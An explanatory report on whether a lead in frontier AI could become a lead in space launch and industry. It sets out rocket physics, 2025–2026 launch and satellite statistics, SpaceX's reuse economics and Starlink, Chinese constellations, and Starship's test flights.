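# Does a lead in frontier AI become a lead in space launch and space industry?

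## What it would mean for an AI lead to become a space lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and most of those companies own no rockets. Space launch, the business of carrying spacecraft from the ground into orbit, also has few large players, with SpaceX and China's space programme well ahead of the rest. The two industries already trade with each other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Whether a company or country that leads in AI could use that lead to get ahead in space depends on some basic facts about rockets.

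### How a rocket reaches orbit

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. Height alone is not enough. NASA's *Flight To Orbit* gives the example of SpaceShipOne, a craft that climbed high enough to be in space but lacked the horizontal speed to stay there. The speed needed for a circular orbit at height h is

v = √( g₀R² / (R + h) )

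where g₀ is the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface and R is the Earth's radius. At a height of 100 miles (160 km) this comes to 17,478 miles per hour, or about 7.8 km per second, and one trip round the planet takes about 88 minutes. Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km.

Gaining that speed takes a great deal of propellant. The rocket equation gives the change in speed a rocket can achieve:

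Δv = vₑ × ln( m₀ / m₁ )

Here vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass of the full rocket and m₁ its mass once the propellant is gone. Fourmilab's *Rocket Science* works through the example of the GEM-60, a solid-fuel booster that weighs 33,638 kg full and 3,941 kg empty, with an exhaust speed of 2,401 m/s. Its top speed, ignoring gravity and air resistance, is 5,148 m/s. That is well short of orbital speed, although 88% of the booster is propellant and it carries no cargo. Because speed grows only with the logarithm of m₀/m₁, propellant would have to make up about 96% of the mass to reach 7.8 km/s with the same exhaust. Liquid fuels with a faster exhaust help, but *Getting to Earth orbit is hard* (2025) observes that chemical rockets can only just reach orbit from a planet as heavy as the Earth.

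Engineers get round the problem by stacking one rocket on another. In the two-stage flight that NASA describes, the vehicle climbs vertically out of the thick lower air, then gradually tips towards the horizontal. Several minutes into the flight, it drops the spent first stage. Without that weight to push, the upper stage accelerates until it reaches the right speed and height, and then its engine cuts off.

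For most of the history of spaceflight, the first stage then fell into the sea. The operator of a reusable rocket recovers one or more stages and flies them again. Recovering the first stage lowers the cost of launch considerably, according to the textbook *Rockets & Launch Vehicles*. SpaceX routinely recovers and reuses the first stage of its Falcon 9. By March 2026 it had reflown a single first stage 34 times, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Its next rocket, Starship, is supposed to return both stages.

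### Mass per year and cost per kilogram

The first of the two main measures of launch capacity is upmass, the total mass of spacecraft carried to orbit in a given period, not counting the rocket. Upmass is a better guide than the number of launches because rockets differ so much in size. A Falcon 9 can lift about 23 tonnes to low Earth orbit, a Falcon Heavy about 64, and SpaceX is designing the current version of Starship to lift 100. Upmass is also a better guide than the number of satellites, which can weigh anywhere from a few kilograms to several tonnes each.

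The other measure is cost per kilogram. SpaceX cites a NASA estimate of about $2,700 per kilogram for Falcon 9, against a historical average of $18,500. For a 23-tonne payload, that estimate works out to roughly $62 million a launch, but 23 tonnes is what the rocket can lift when SpaceX discards the whole vehicle, and few customers use that full capacity. New Space Economy, a website on the space business, adds that kilograms to low Earth orbit are not interchangeable, because customers also care about schedule, volume and destination orbit. The price of a launch also differs from its cost to SpaceX, which does not publish costs for individual missions.

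Both measures are needed, because a cheap rocket that seldom flies carries little to orbit, and a government can fly often at a cost no business could bear. For example, SpaceX's plan for orbital data centres (satellites that carry AI chips and run them on sunlight) calls for launching about one million tonnes to orbit each year at full scale. All of SpaceX's launches up to March 2026 carried about 7,400 tonnes in total. At $2,700 per kilogram, launching a million tonnes would cost $2.7 trillion a year, so the plan needs a rocket that flies far more often than Falcon 9 and is far cheaper.

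### What space industry includes

Launch is a small part of the space business by revenue. Space Foundation's *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) puts the whole space economy at $686 billion in 2025 and the value of all orbital launches at $19.2 billion, less than 3% of the total. The spacecraft that entered service that year were worth $65.4 billion. The largest item by far was services that use satellite positioning, such as phone maps and vehicle fleet management, at $279.9 billion. The Satellite Industry Association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026) has a narrower scope and puts the total at $429 billion, including $20.4 billion for satellite manufacturing and $12.4 billion for commercial launch, which is also less than 3%.

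Still, everything else in orbit depends on launch, and the firm that controls launch can earn its money elsewhere. SpaceX's main source of income is Starlink, a constellation (a coordinated fleet) of about 9,600 satellites that provides internet access. In 2025 its connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, took in $11.4 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for the part of the company that sells launches. Starlink also gives SpaceX's rockets steady work. A newcomer without a constellation lacks this captive demand, meaning launches that a rocket company buys from itself.

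Manufacturing in space is still mostly a future business. Space Foundation counts $304 million of revenue in 2025 for servicing, assembly and manufacturing in orbit combined, and the most mature of these activities is extending the lives of old satellites. Commercial work on the Moon brought in $364 million, largely from government customers. SpaceX lists manufacturing in orbit and on the Moon, and asteroid mining, among its "future markets". If these activities led to a factory on the Moon that used lunar material, not every kilogram would have to be launched from Earth, and upmass would no longer limit what anyone could build in space.

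### Leads and conversion

An AI lead is how long one actor has a given AI capability before its closest rival does. A launch lead is an advantage in how much mass an actor can put into orbit per year and in the cost per kilogram. Conversion means turning an advantage in one field into an advantage in another.

An AI lead is measured in months and a space lead in tonnes and dollars, so whether one can become the other depends largely on how fast the challenger's launch capacity can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading launcher carries 1,600 tonnes a year and a challenger with better AI carries 100. The challenger has to double its capacity four times to draw level, even if the leader does not grow. If capacity doubles every year, this takes four years. If the challenger's AI lead lasts only one year, its capacity must double every three months to draw level before that lead ends.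 It might still catch up later, since it keeps the factories and launch pads it has built, but its rivals would then have equally good AI to apply to a larger business.

Diffusion shortens an AI lead as trade, copying, hiring or theft spreads the technology to others. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The model's makers copied and improved on training techniques from American companies. Rocket technology also spreads, but a rival who understands a reusable booster must still build and fly one.

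### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI will transform the space business may mean any of three things.

People who say an AI lead becomes a space lead may mean that AI helps everyone's space industry. This is the easiest claim to believe. If AI models can shorten engine design or find faults in test data, every rocket company that can pay for them gains. Forethought gives an example from manufacturing generally, in which an American AI system teaches workers in Germany to make better machines in their existing factories. The machines end up in Germany, so the AI's owner earns a fee while the factory's owner gets the output. If the factory were a rocket plant, the AI lead would strengthen whoever already builds rockets.

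A stronger claim is that AI helps the AI leader more than its rivals. For this to hold, the leader has to use its best models only for its own projects or charge so much for them that it gets most of the benefit. How much it can charge depends heavily on competition. In the German example, a single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains, whereas several competing AI companies might leave most of the gains with the factory. The second case looks closer to present conditions because several companies now sell frontier models, though a large enough jump by one of them could change that.

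The strongest claim is that AI helps its leader enough to overtake those who now lead in space. This claim can be false even if the AI leader benefits most. With the same invented figures, if AI doubled the established launcher's capacity from 1,600 tonnes to 3,200 and quadrupled the challenger's from 100 to 400, the challenger would gain more in proportion, but the gap between them would grow from 1,500 tonnes to 2,800. An AI lead would fully convert into a launch lead only if the challenger overtook the established launcher, and evidence that AI makes rocket engineers more productive does not show that this would happen.

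### Who might hold the real advantage

The AI leader is one of three candidates for the space lead. The case for it is that every stage of building a rocket takes skilled thinking, and an actor with far more of it could design better vehicles, run better factories, or earn enough money elsewhere to buy what it lacks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper also published by Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It predicts slower gains in fields that depend on expensive or slow experiments. Rocketry seems to be one of these fields, because it depends on flight tests.

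Another candidate is the launch leader, which already has the rockets, launch sites, flight record and captive demand. It can sell transport to AI companies or withhold it, and it can also acquire an AI business, as SpaceX did in February 2026 when it bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing on the ground, at $15 billion a year, would be more than three times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's launch business.

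The last candidate is the holder of energy and factories. An actor's industrial base is the energy supply, factories, machines, materials and skilled workers it can command, and it needs them to make both chips and rockets. This base would matter even more in an industrial explosion, a predicted period in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves, so that physical output grows ever faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this would shift power towards countries able to expand their industrial base fastest, for instance because they save and reinvest more of what they produce. If so, the actor with the best models in the first year may matter less than the one with the most factories for those models to run.

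The answer can differ for companies and for countries. A company that leads in AI but has no rockets must buy or rent them, build its own, or merge with a company that has them. A country may already have both kinds of company. American firms build many of the strongest models and carry out most of the world's launches, so the United States has little need to turn an AI lead into a space lead. The open question is whether AI would help it stay ahead of China, which has a larger manufacturing base. For China, the question is whether its factories could make up for a deficit in AI or in launch.

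Companies and countries also have different weaknesses. Forethought considers a company more likely than a country to coordinate its own actions and refuse trades that would help its rivals catch up. But a company starts small, and even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy it a dominant share of the world's productive physical capital, which the essay puts at about $400 trillion. A company also needs a regulator's permission to fly. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), written for its European share offering, lists delays in getting launch and re-entry licences from the US Federal Aviation Administration among the chief risks to the business. A government faces no such regulator at home, but its own companies may compete to sell abroad the technology it would like to keep.

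### Why it matters who builds in space first

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Human energy use is only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Civilisation therefore uses energy equal to roughly one part in 22 trillion of the Sun's output.

The Earth's physical limits will not force anyone to go to space for energy soon, because capturing 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide a hundred times the energy people use now. The Earth offers perhaps another factor of a hundred beyond that, while space offers a factor of billions, along with the metals in asteroids and on the Moon. The first actor to learn to build in space with materials found there could control far larger resources than any on Earth, although writers disagree about whether being first would let it keep others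 out.

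## Who leads in AI, launch and satellite building today

The United States leads in both frontier AI and space launch, and China comes second in both. Within each country, however, the companies that build the best AI models are different from the ones that launch rockets.

### Launches and upmass in 2026

BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026), a quarterly tally by a space research firm, lists 81 orbital launches between April and June 2026. Six American companies made 47 of them (58%), China made 26 (32%) and Russia made 4. The launches carried an estimated 733 tonnes of spacecraft, 2% less than in the same quarter of 2025. SpaceX carried about 491 tonnes of that, or 67%.

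The pace of launches held steady over the summer. Dexter (2026), in *В августе 2026 года ракеты стартовали почти каждый день*, counted 205 launches worldwide by the end of August. Half of the 26 launches in August were Falcon 9 flights. China made 70 launches in the first nine months of the year, 19% more than in the same months of 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026). It had made 80 by early November, according to the Chinese news report *中国星网GW星座组网进程如何 规模化部署加速推进* (2026). That was 13 fewer than in all of 2025.

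China is much further behind the United States in satellite mass than in number of launches. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps an independent catalogue of everything in orbit, and *Satellite statistics* on his site, Jonathan's Space Pages, puts the mass of satellites launched so far in 2026 at 2,121 tonnes. American satellites account for 1,811 tonnes (85%) and Chinese ones for 215 tonnes (10%). McDowell sorts satellites by owner, so an American satellite on a European rocket counts as American.

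### Why estimates of SpaceX's share differ

Published figures for SpaceX's share of world launch range from about 50% to more than 80%, mostly because they measure different things.

SpaceX made about half of the world's launches in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026). The 2025 edition of BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* gives SpaceX 82% of the mass and 85% of the spacecraft launched that year. SpaceX's share of mass is higher than its share of launches because, on BryceTech's numbers, its average launch carried about 13.5 tonnes and the average launch by anyone else about 3 tonnes.

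SpaceX's share of mass also depends on the period measured. It was 82% for the whole of 2025 but 67% in the second quarter of 2026. The share fell mostly because all other launchers together carried about 241 tonnes that quarter, twice their quarterly average for 2025. SpaceX carried about 12% less than its own 2025 quarterly average, but even if it had matched that average, its share would have fallen to about 70%. One quarter is too little evidence to call this a trend. BryceTech attributes the quarter's changes in launches and total mass launched to modest fluctuation, and a few large spacecraft can shift a single quarter's figures. Spacecraft heavier than 1,200 kg made up 22% of the mass in that quarter, compared with 15% in 2025.

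The remaining differences come from method. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *SpaceX's hold over orbit matches East India Company's grip on maritime trade* (2026), the economist Alessio Terzi of the University of Cambridge puts SpaceX's share of the mass launched to orbit in 2025 at around 75%, though the article also describes the share as approaching 80%. SpaceX tells investors that it has carried over 80% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide in every year since 2023. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of its prospectus, includes all payload in this measure, so the company's own Starlink satellites count.

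Many owners do not publish their satellites' mass, and nobody can weigh the satellites independently, so every total is partly an estimate. For 2025, BryceTech's world total is 2,712 tonnes and McDowell's is 3,194 tonnes, 18% higher. BryceTech's figure for SpaceX is 82% of its own total but would be 70% of McDowell's. SpaceX's share for all of 2025 therefore seems to be between 70% and a little over 80%.

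SpaceX's share of American launches also depends on which launches are counted. Terzi's figure of 94% matches Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, which lists 170 SpaceX attempts, including Starship tests, out of 181. BryceTech counts 193 American launches because it includes Rocket Lab, which is headquartered in the United States but flies mostly from New Zealand. SpaceX's 165 Falcon 9 flights are 85% of that total.

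On any of these counts, America leads in launch largely because of SpaceX. Other American companies made 28 launches in 2025, while China made 93. China spread its launches more widely, with ten organisations flying 25 types of rocket that year, compared with six American companies flying eight, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026). The largest Chinese launch organisation, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), ranked second in the world after SpaceX.

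### Satellites in orbit and on order

SpaceX is just as strong in satellites. McDowell's *Space Statistics* (2026) lists 16,810 active satellites in orbit on 17 September 2026, of which 11,114 (66%) were Starlinks. Starlink's share by mass was lower, at 54%, because the average Starlink weighs about 550 kg, compared with about 900 kg for other active satellites. azmth's *How Many Satellites Are in Orbit?* (2026), which draws on a separate catalogue, lists 11,186 Starlinks as of 28 November.

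SpaceX had 9,399 working Starlinks at the end of 2025, so the constellation grew by more than five satellites a day over the next eleven months. SpaceX had to build satellites faster than that, because old ones keep coming down. Of the 10,801 Starlinks launched by late December 2025, 1,391 had re-entered the atmosphere, mostly because SpaceX deliberately retired them. A constellation of this kind needs replacement launches even after it reaches full size.

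Amazon is building Starlink's main American rival, Amazon Leo. It passed 400 satellites on 24 November 2026, when a European rocket delivered another 36 (Jewett, 2026, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*). Starlink is about 28 times larger. On 3 December, Amazon (2026) announced that it had bought 120 launches on New Glenn, the reusable rocket of Blue Origin, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owns. The launches are meant to carry more than 5,000 satellites, starting in 2029. Seventy of them will use a larger version of New Glenn that can lift the equivalent of more than 70 of today's Leo satellites at once. Amazon plans a constellation of more than 7,000 satellites, not counting a separate system that would connect mobile phones.

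Amazon already had more than 100 launches on order for its satellites from several companies, including SpaceX, its largest competitor in satellite internet. Amazon can afford an order that large, but placing it does not make rockets available any sooner.

China is building two large, state-backed constellations. Guowang ("national network") is planned to have 12,992 satellites and Qianfan ("thousand sails") 15,000. In July 2026, Qianfan had 238 satellites in orbit and Guowang about 180, according to cislunarspace.cn (2026). Together they had about 1.5% of the planned number, and less than 4% as many satellites as Starlink. China launched two more batches of Guowang satellites in November.

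Both projects are behind schedule. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists 2030 as the target for completing them and considers China not on track. More recent Chinese plans for Guowang are slower, with about 1,300 satellites in orbit by the end of 2029 and all 12,992 by 2035. Even this schedule would require China to launch nearly 2,000 satellites a year in the early 2030s, compared with the 371 satellites of all kinds it launched in 2025. China in Space's *China's Mega-Constellations Mega-Article* gives nearer-term targets of 310 Guowang satellites in 2026 and 900 in 2027. About 180 were in orbit in July, including those from earlier years, so the 2026 target looked hard to reach.

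A shortage of rockets seems to be a large part of the problem. Qianfan's operator originally wanted 648 satellites in orbit by the end of 2025, but by October it had launched only 108, of which 14 had failed, according to CircleID. The operator struggled to find rockets that could carry full batches of 18 and has since awarded contracts worth $187 million to three other Chinese launch companies. Reusable rockets could ease the shortage. In 2026 a subsidiary of CASC caught a returning first stage in a net at sea, which the OECD describes as China's first recovery of an orbital booster.

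Almost all of this industry makes its equipment in factories on the ground, for use in space. Of the spacecraft launched in the second quarter of 2026, 86% were for communications and 8% for observing the Earth. BryceTech sorts the rest into technology development, science, transport of crew and cargo, and "other", with no category for manufacturing. BryceTech's *Q4 2025 Global Space Activity* describes services in orbit, such as repairing or refuelling satellites, as moving from research to operational pilots. No company or country has a meaningful lead in making things in space, because hardly anyone does it yet.

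### Who leads in frontier AI

The strongest AI models on the market in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, all from American companies. Their ranking depends on the task, because AI ability has no standard unit of measurement, and it can change with the next release. A developer may also keep its best model for its own use, in which case public comparisons understate its lead.

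The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading models. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A rocket company anywhere can therefore use AI that is only slightly out of date without the leading developers' permission, which limits how much those developers can gain by keeping their models from rivals.

SpaceX's Grok models do not lead the field, although its prospectus calls Grok a frontier model. The prospectus also describes a "gigawatt-scale" cluster of data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi for training AI. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX sells computing power to Anthropic, whose models are better than Grok, so a company evidently needs more than electricity and chips to lead.

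The table sets the main actors side by side. Launch and satellite figures are for 2026 unless it gives another year.

| Actor | Frontier AI | Launch | Satellites | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | First | First, with 47 of 81 launches in the second quarter | First, with 85% of the mass launched so far this year | Second-largest electricity producer |
| China | Second, some months behind | Second, with 26 of 81 launches | Second, with 10% of the mass | Largest electricity producer |
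| SpaceX | Grok, not in front | First, with 67% of upmass in the second quarter | First, with about 11,200 Starlinks | Gigawatt-scale data centres |
| Anthropic | In front | None | None | Rents computing, partly from SpaceX |
| OpenAI | In front | None | None | Relies heavily on partners' data centres |
| Google | In front | None | No large constellation | Owns large data centres |
| Amazon | Own models, not in front | Buys from several companies | More than 400, with over 7,000 planned | Owns large data centres |
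| Chinese AI developers | Best open-weight models | None | No large constellation | Use China's grid |
| CASC | No frontier model | Second in launches in 2025 | Launches Guowang satellites | Uses China's grid |

The countries that lead in AI also lead in space, but the companies do not. The three companies with the best AI models would all have to hire another company to put a satellite into orbit. SpaceX is the only company in the table that has both rockets and a large AI business, and it leads only in rockets. Amazon has a satellite constellation and its own AI models but leads in neither field. The split is the same in China, where the leading AI developers do not build rockets and CASC does not build leading AI models.

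### Why the same two countries lead in both

One possible explanation for why the same countries lead in AI and space is that American AI helped produce America's lead in space. Another is that capital, skilled people and a large home market helped the United States and China build both industries, without either industry doing much for the other.

SpaceX's lead in launch came before the current lead in frontier AI, so the AI lead cannot have created it, though it might still help to extend it. SpaceX's share of the mass launched worldwide was below 10% in 2014, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy, and it rose as the company learned to reuse its rockets from 2016 onwards. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. By SpaceX's own count, its share was already above 80% in 2023, when AI models were still poor at engineering.

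A lead in space has not readily become a lead in AI either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became leaders in AI without owning rockets. SpaceX dominated launch long before it bought xAI, and xAI's models have not overtaken those of the leaders.

A common cause fits the split between companies better. A country with plenty of money for risky projects and many good engineers can support different companies building different things. In the United States, much of the money comes from investors and the profits of large technology companies. Amazon can order 120 launches three years before the first flight because its other businesses can pay for them. NASA and the armed forces also buy launches. In China, the state plays a larger part. MERICS calls the state's support for satellite constellations unmatched, and in early 2026 the government declared aerospace an emerging pillar industry of the national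 economy. The contribution of talent is harder to quantify, although rocket companies and AI developers both need programmers and engineers.

Market size cannot be the whole explanation. The European Union's economy is about as large as China's, but Europe attempted only eight orbital launches in 2025 and has no company among the leading AI developers. Perhaps leading in both fields depends on whether investors or a government can put a great deal of money into a few projects, which is harder when many national governments each want a share of the work. Russia has a much smaller economy and no leading AI model, yet it made 17 launches in 2025, about twice as many as Europe. It inherited its rockets and launch sites from the Soviet Union, so a country can evidently keep launching for decades after the conditions that created its space programme have gone.

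The match between the national rankings is also weak evidence for any theory, because it involves only two countries. If the United States and China were certain to take the top two places in both fields, chance alone would put them in the same order half the time. The American lead in launch also depends on one company. A common cause can explain why a company like SpaceX was more likely to arise in the United States than in most places, but not why only one did. If SpaceX had gone bankrupt in its early years, China might now be ahead in launches. America's AI lead depends less on a single company, since any one of its three leading developers could fail without China taking first place.

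Conversion could still have begun more recently. If it had, and American space companies were gaining more from AI than Chinese ones, the gap in mass launched between the two countries should be widening. So far it is not. American satellites launched in 2025 had 8.6 times the total mass of Chinese ones, according to Aviation Week's report of McDowell's data. Figures from Jonathan's Space Pages work out to 8.4 times for 2026 so far. This is only a rough test, because most rockets that flew in 2026 were designed before AI models could do much engineering. Any effect would probably appear first in how quickly companies develop new rockets, and only some years later in the mass they carry to orbit.

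## How a launch lead is built and how long it lasts

SpaceX built its launch lead before AI could do much engineering, so its history is a baseline for how long it takes to build such a lead, and for rivals to catch up, when people do nearly all the thinking. SpaceX landed the first stage of an orbital rocket for the first time in December 2015, and nobody else did so for almost ten years.

### From one landing to routine reuse

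A first stage, or booster, can return and land only if it keeps some propellant in reserve. After the upper stage separates, the booster turns round, fires some of its engines to slow its fall, steers through the air and fires again just before it touches down. A Falcon 9 can lift 23 tonnes if its booster is discarded, but less if the booster returns, because the reserve propellant and landing legs add mass that could have been cargo.

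SpaceX first reflew a booster in 2017. By March 2026, used boosters had flown more than 540 of its roughly 650 orbital launches, according to SpaceX. By August, the record for a single booster was 35 reflights, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026).

How much this saves depends on how much of the cost is in the booster. Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026) puts the first stage at about 70% of the cost of a rocket and propellant at only 1 to 3% of the cost of a launch. Using 70% as a rough share of the whole launch, and ignoring inspection and repair, the cost of each launch when a booster flies n times, compared with a rocket that flies once, is

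c(n) = 0.30 + 0.70 / n

Flying each booster twice cuts the cost per launch to 65% of the original, ten flights cut it to 37%, and 35 flights to 32%. Most of the saving comes from the first ten flights. After that, nearly all the remaining cost is in the upper stage and launch operations, which is why SpaceX wants its next rocket to return both stages. Repairs reduce the saving. If preparing a booster to fly again cost a tenth as much as building a new one, ten flights would cut the cost per launch to about 43%.

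Reuse also reduces the number of boosters the factory has to build. If SpaceX had thrown away the booster after each of its 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025, it would have had to build more than three boosters a week, each with nine engines. It still had to build a new upper stage for each flight, or one every two days or so.

Engineers can also take returned boosters apart and see which parts have worn out. The makers of a single-use rocket have only the data it transmitted before it fell into the sea. Each inspection helps SpaceX judge how many more flights a part can stand, so boosters fly more often and produce more worn parts to study.

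### Lower costs, higher prices

SpaceX's figure of $2,700 per kilogram for Falcon 9 is for the first version of the rocket, in 2010. The company's prospectus gives $1,400 for the first Falcon Heavy, in 2018. Reuse cannot explain the fall from the historical average to $2,700, because SpaceX did not land a booster until 2015. The company probably achieved most of that reduction through simpler designs and by making many of its own parts.

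These figures also seem to be prices divided by the largest load each rocket could carry. The price customers pay has not fallen since SpaceX learned to reuse boosters. According to Reuters, a Falcon 9 launch rose from about $54 million in 2013 to about $74 million in 2026. That 37% increase is close to general US inflation over the same years. SpaceX also made the rocket more powerful in that time, so customers get somewhat more for their money, but the gain is much smaller than the saving in the formula above. At $74 million, a launch carrying 13.5 tonnes, SpaceX's average load in 2025, would cost about $5,500 per kilogram.

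SpaceX seems to have kept most of the saving. Its space business, which includes launches for customers, made an operating loss of $657 million in 2025 after spending $3.0 billion on developing Starship. Without that spending, it would have made about $2.3 billion on revenue of $4.1 billion. Some of the revenue comes from carrying astronauts and other government work, so this is only a rough guide to the profit on an ordinary launch. Still, it suggests that SpaceX could cut its prices a lot. A rival that matched only the $74 million price would not have matched SpaceX's cost, and could lose its customers in a price war.

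### The learning curve

Practice lowers costs too. On a learning curve, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed fraction each time the total number ever made doubles. The American engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft factories in 1936. If the first unit costs C₁ and each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction r, then unit number x costs

C(x) = C₁ × (1 − r)^(log₂ x)

Suppose a company's first launch costs $100 million and each doubling of its total number of launches cuts the cost per launch by 15%. The second launch costs $85 million, the fourth $72 million and the eighth $61 million. A leader on its 650th launch pays about $22 million, while a rival on its tenth pays $58 million, a gap of $36 million.

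If the leader makes 160 launches a year over the next three years and the rival makes 70 in total, the leader reaches launch number 1,130. That is less than one doubling, so its cost falls only to $19 million. The rival reaches launch number 80, which is three doublings, and its cost falls to $36 million. The cost gap shrinks to about $17 million, even though the leader makes almost seven times as many launches.

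A lead in experience therefore shrinks fastest at the start, if the rival can afford its expensive early launches. Closing the gap completely takes far longer, because the rival would have to match the leader's total number of launches. The rival might catch up faster than the curve implies if it can hire the leader's engineers or copy designs that already work.

Nobody outside SpaceX knows the true value of r for Falcon 9, but how often a single design flies matters. China's 93 launches in 2025 used 25 types of rocket, an average of fewer than four launches per type. Chinese engineers as a group have a lot of launch experience, but much less with any one vehicle than SpaceX has with Falcon 9.

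### Starlink fills the extra flights

A company that can suddenly fly ten times as often needs ten times as much payload to carry. Without that demand, reuse can be a bad investment. A company that makes eight launches a year with boosters that last ten flights needs less than one new booster a year, so its factory would stand idle most of the time while still costing money. This is one reason other launch companies were slow to copy SpaceX.

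SpaceX solved the problem by becoming its own largest customer. The cycle had already started when it began launching Starlink satellites in 2019, two years after its first reflight, but Starlink's demand for launches allowed the cycle to keep growing. Starlink's share of Falcon 9 flights rose from 54% in 2020 to about 79% in the first seven months of 2026, according to a Reuters analysis of McDowell's launch data. Only ten of SpaceX's 38 launches in the second quarter of 2026 were for outside customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At that rate, outside customers would give it about 40 launches a year, too few to spread the cost of its launch sites, factories and staff as thinly as it does now.

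Starlink gains just as much from the arrangement. At the list price of $74 million, the other 28 launches that quarter would have cost about $2.1 billion. Payload (2026) puts Starlink's revenue for the quarter at $4.3 billion, so launches at list price would have taken almost half of it. Matt Desch, head of the satellite company Iridium, told Reuters that Starlink probably would not exist if it had had to pay another company $10 billion to $20 billion for launches.

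A rival therefore has to copy two businesses that support each other. Rocket Lab, a smaller American launch company, seems to have drawn this conclusion. It is developing a larger reusable rocket, Neutron, and is buying Iridium for $8 billion. Iridium will eventually need to replace its satellites, which would give Neutron some demand from within the company.

### Ten years to the next landing

SpaceX tells investors that its 2015 landing gave it "at least a 10-year lead over the industry". That is about right for a first landing. Blue Origin was next, landing the booster of its New Glenn rocket in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX. Two Chinese organisations followed within about nine months. The CASC subsidiary caught a Long March-10B first stage at sea on 10 July 2026, and the private company LandSpace landed the first stage of its Zhuque-3 on 19 August.

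LandSpace's Zhuque-3 combines features of SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Starship. It has nine first-stage engines and lands on legs, like Falcon 9, but it has a stainless steel body and burns methane, like Starship. On its first flight, in December 2025, the upper stage reached orbit but the booster was lost. LandSpace then reduced the number of engines that fire for landing, improved the software that predicts the landing point and strengthened the vehicle against the heat and forces of re-entry. The second attempt succeeded eight months after the first.

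A first recovery is a long way from routine reuse. LandSpace says Zhuque-3 is moving from recovery tests to reuse tests. Its engineers have to inspect the engines, tanks and landing legs, estimate how much life is left in them, and find out how much time and money another flight takes. The company won't know whether reuse saves money until they have done this. SpaceX took more than a year to go from its first landing to its first reflight, and about nine more years to refly one booster 34 times.

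Rivals also cannot launch often. According to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026), Blue Origin spent more than $10 billion over a decade to reach orbit once, while SpaceX had completed 611 flights. Launching often requires a factory that can build hundreds of upper stages, crews who can prepare a rocket in days, and several launch pads. SpaceX flies Falcon 9 from both Florida and California, so an accident at one site would not necessarily stop its launches from the other.

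Blue Origin had no such reserve in 2026. Its New Glenn rocket exploded in May on its launch pad in Florida, the only site it had flown from. Reuters reported in August that New Glenn would not return to flight before the end of the year. Vulcan, the rocket of United Launch Alliance (ULA, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin), had been out of service since February because of a booster problem. Two of SpaceX's main American competitors therefore could not launch these rockets for much of the year. Amazon's order in December suggests that at least one large customer still expects New Glenn to become dependable.

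How long the lead lasts depends on what one measures. SpaceX's lead in landing boosters lasted almost ten years and is over. Its lead in reusing them many times has lasted about nine years so far, and its lead in upmass, the mass carried to orbit, is still very large. SpaceX took about eight years from its first landing to reach more than 80% of the world's upmass. If LandSpace or Blue Origin grew at the same pace, it would reach that size in about 2033 or 2034. It could happen sooner, because followers can avoid some of the leader's mistakes. But SpaceX grew when no one else had a reusable rocket, and its followers will have to compete with it for customers.

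### Starship could renew the lead

While rivals learn to land boosters, SpaceX is trying to make both stages of Starship reusable, and had spent more than $15 billion on the rocket by mid-2026. Full reuse would remove most of the 30% of launch cost that remains in the formula above, apart from repairs, propellant and operations.

The upper stage is much harder to recover than the booster. It reaches orbital speed, so it has to survive far more heat on the way down, and every kilogram of heat shield or landing equipment reduces the cargo by a kilogram. A kilogram added to the booster reduces the cargo by much less, because the booster drops away early in the flight.

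SpaceX first flew V3, the current version of Starship, on the programme's 12th test flight in May 2026. Flight 13, on 24 July, did not go to orbit, and its booster made a "hard" splashdown off Texas, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026). Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit, after a decade of development, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026). Starship released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, and SpaceX brought the upper stage back early, after about three hours.

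Flight 15 took off on 13 November and released 26 more satellites. The upper stage circled the Earth 14 times, and after 22.5 hours two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it, the first time anyone had caught a Starship upper stage. But SpaceX lost the booster. Its engines stopped too early on the way down, and its guidance system steered it into the sea (ABC News, *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms*, 2026). SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights (Boyle, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, 2026), but all three were an older version.

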